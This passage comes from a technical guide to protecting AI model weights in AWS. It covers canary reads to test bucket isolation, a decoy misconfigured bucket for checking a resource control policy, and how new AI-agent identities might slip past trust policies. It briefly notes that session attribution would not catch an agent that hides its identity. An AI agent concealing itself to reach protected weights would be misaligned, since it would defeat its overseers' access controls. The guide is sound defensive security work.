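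The developer could test the isolation by putting a harmless file in `model-weights` and trying to read it from TRAINING, from CORPORATE, from an account outside the organization, and with no identity at all. The roles making the requests need their own permission to read the file, as with any cross-account read. `loader` should read the same file each time to confirm that it exists, because S3 gives a caller who can't list the bucket the same "access denied" error for a missing file as for a forbidden one. Without this check, a misspelled file name would make the test appear to pass. The same outside roles should also try to assume each role in WEIGHTS.

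In the timeline above, a test from TRAINING every five minutes would have managed to read the file by 10:05, when the job had copied at most 75 GB. The test works because the faulty statement admits everyone in the organization. If the statement had named a single account belonging to a competitor, every test would have failed and the grant would have gone undetected. A solver is much better at finding narrow grants like that.

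With a correct bucket policy, AWS refuses the outside requests whether or not the RCP is working. To test the RCP, the developer can create a second bucket in WEIGHTS that contains only a harmless file and give it the faulty policy. Then only the RCP stops a role in TRAINING that has permission to read the file from reading it. If that role can read the file, someone has removed or weakened the RCP, and the developer learns of it within minutes. The external analyzer will report the second bucket, and the developer should archive that one finding by hand instead of writing an archive rule that might hide others.

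### Do agent identities add a new kind of principal?

AWS previewed separate identities for AI agents at its re:Invent conference in December 2026. Until now, agents have mostly used the same principals as everything else. AWS says that developers who set up an agent on a laptop often give it their own administrator credentials or a shared role. A policy tool then treats the agent and the developer as one principal. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, shows how to separate them in CloudTrail by adding details of the agent's session to the token it signs in with. The method relies on agents identifying themselves to the programs they start, so it is better for tracing mistakes than for catching an agent that hides.

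Agents hosted on AWS's AgentCore service already have "workload identities". AWS's *Understanding workload identities* describes them as using ordinary IAM roles to reach AWS resources, so a policy check doesn't need to treat them differently. For example, if an agent runs as `loader`, the checks on `loader` apply to it.

AWS's new feature may work differently. 林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, reports that it gives each running program its own identity under SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. AWS's token service compares the program's actual environment with a template, then issues two types of credentials, one lasting up to an hour and the other up to 12 hours. The preview supports AgentCore and EKS.

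That account doesn't explain whether an agent then acts through a role or appears in policies under its own name. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), published three days earlier, says the relation to existing roles and policies was still unclear. AWS may therefore have added a new kind of principal, and a developer should check the preview's technical documentation to find out before letting any such agent into WEIGHTS.

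If the agents act through roles, the trust policy is still the one to check. According to 林, identity providers can now serve a whole organization. If the trust policy on `loader` accepted any identity from the organization's provider, it might admit agents in TRAINING and CORPORATE, much as the faulty bucket policy admits their roles.

If agents are a new kind of principal, every tool that lists principals by type needs an update. IAM Access Analyzer's internal findings, for example, have so far covered only users and roles. The RCP above is less likely to need an update, because it denies everyone whose account isn't WEIGHTS, and AWS treats `StringNotEquals` as true when a request has no account number. It would let a new kind of identity through only if AWS labeled the request as coming from WEIGHTS. A developer can test this by giving an agent in TRAINING one of the new identities and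 having it try to read the harmless file.
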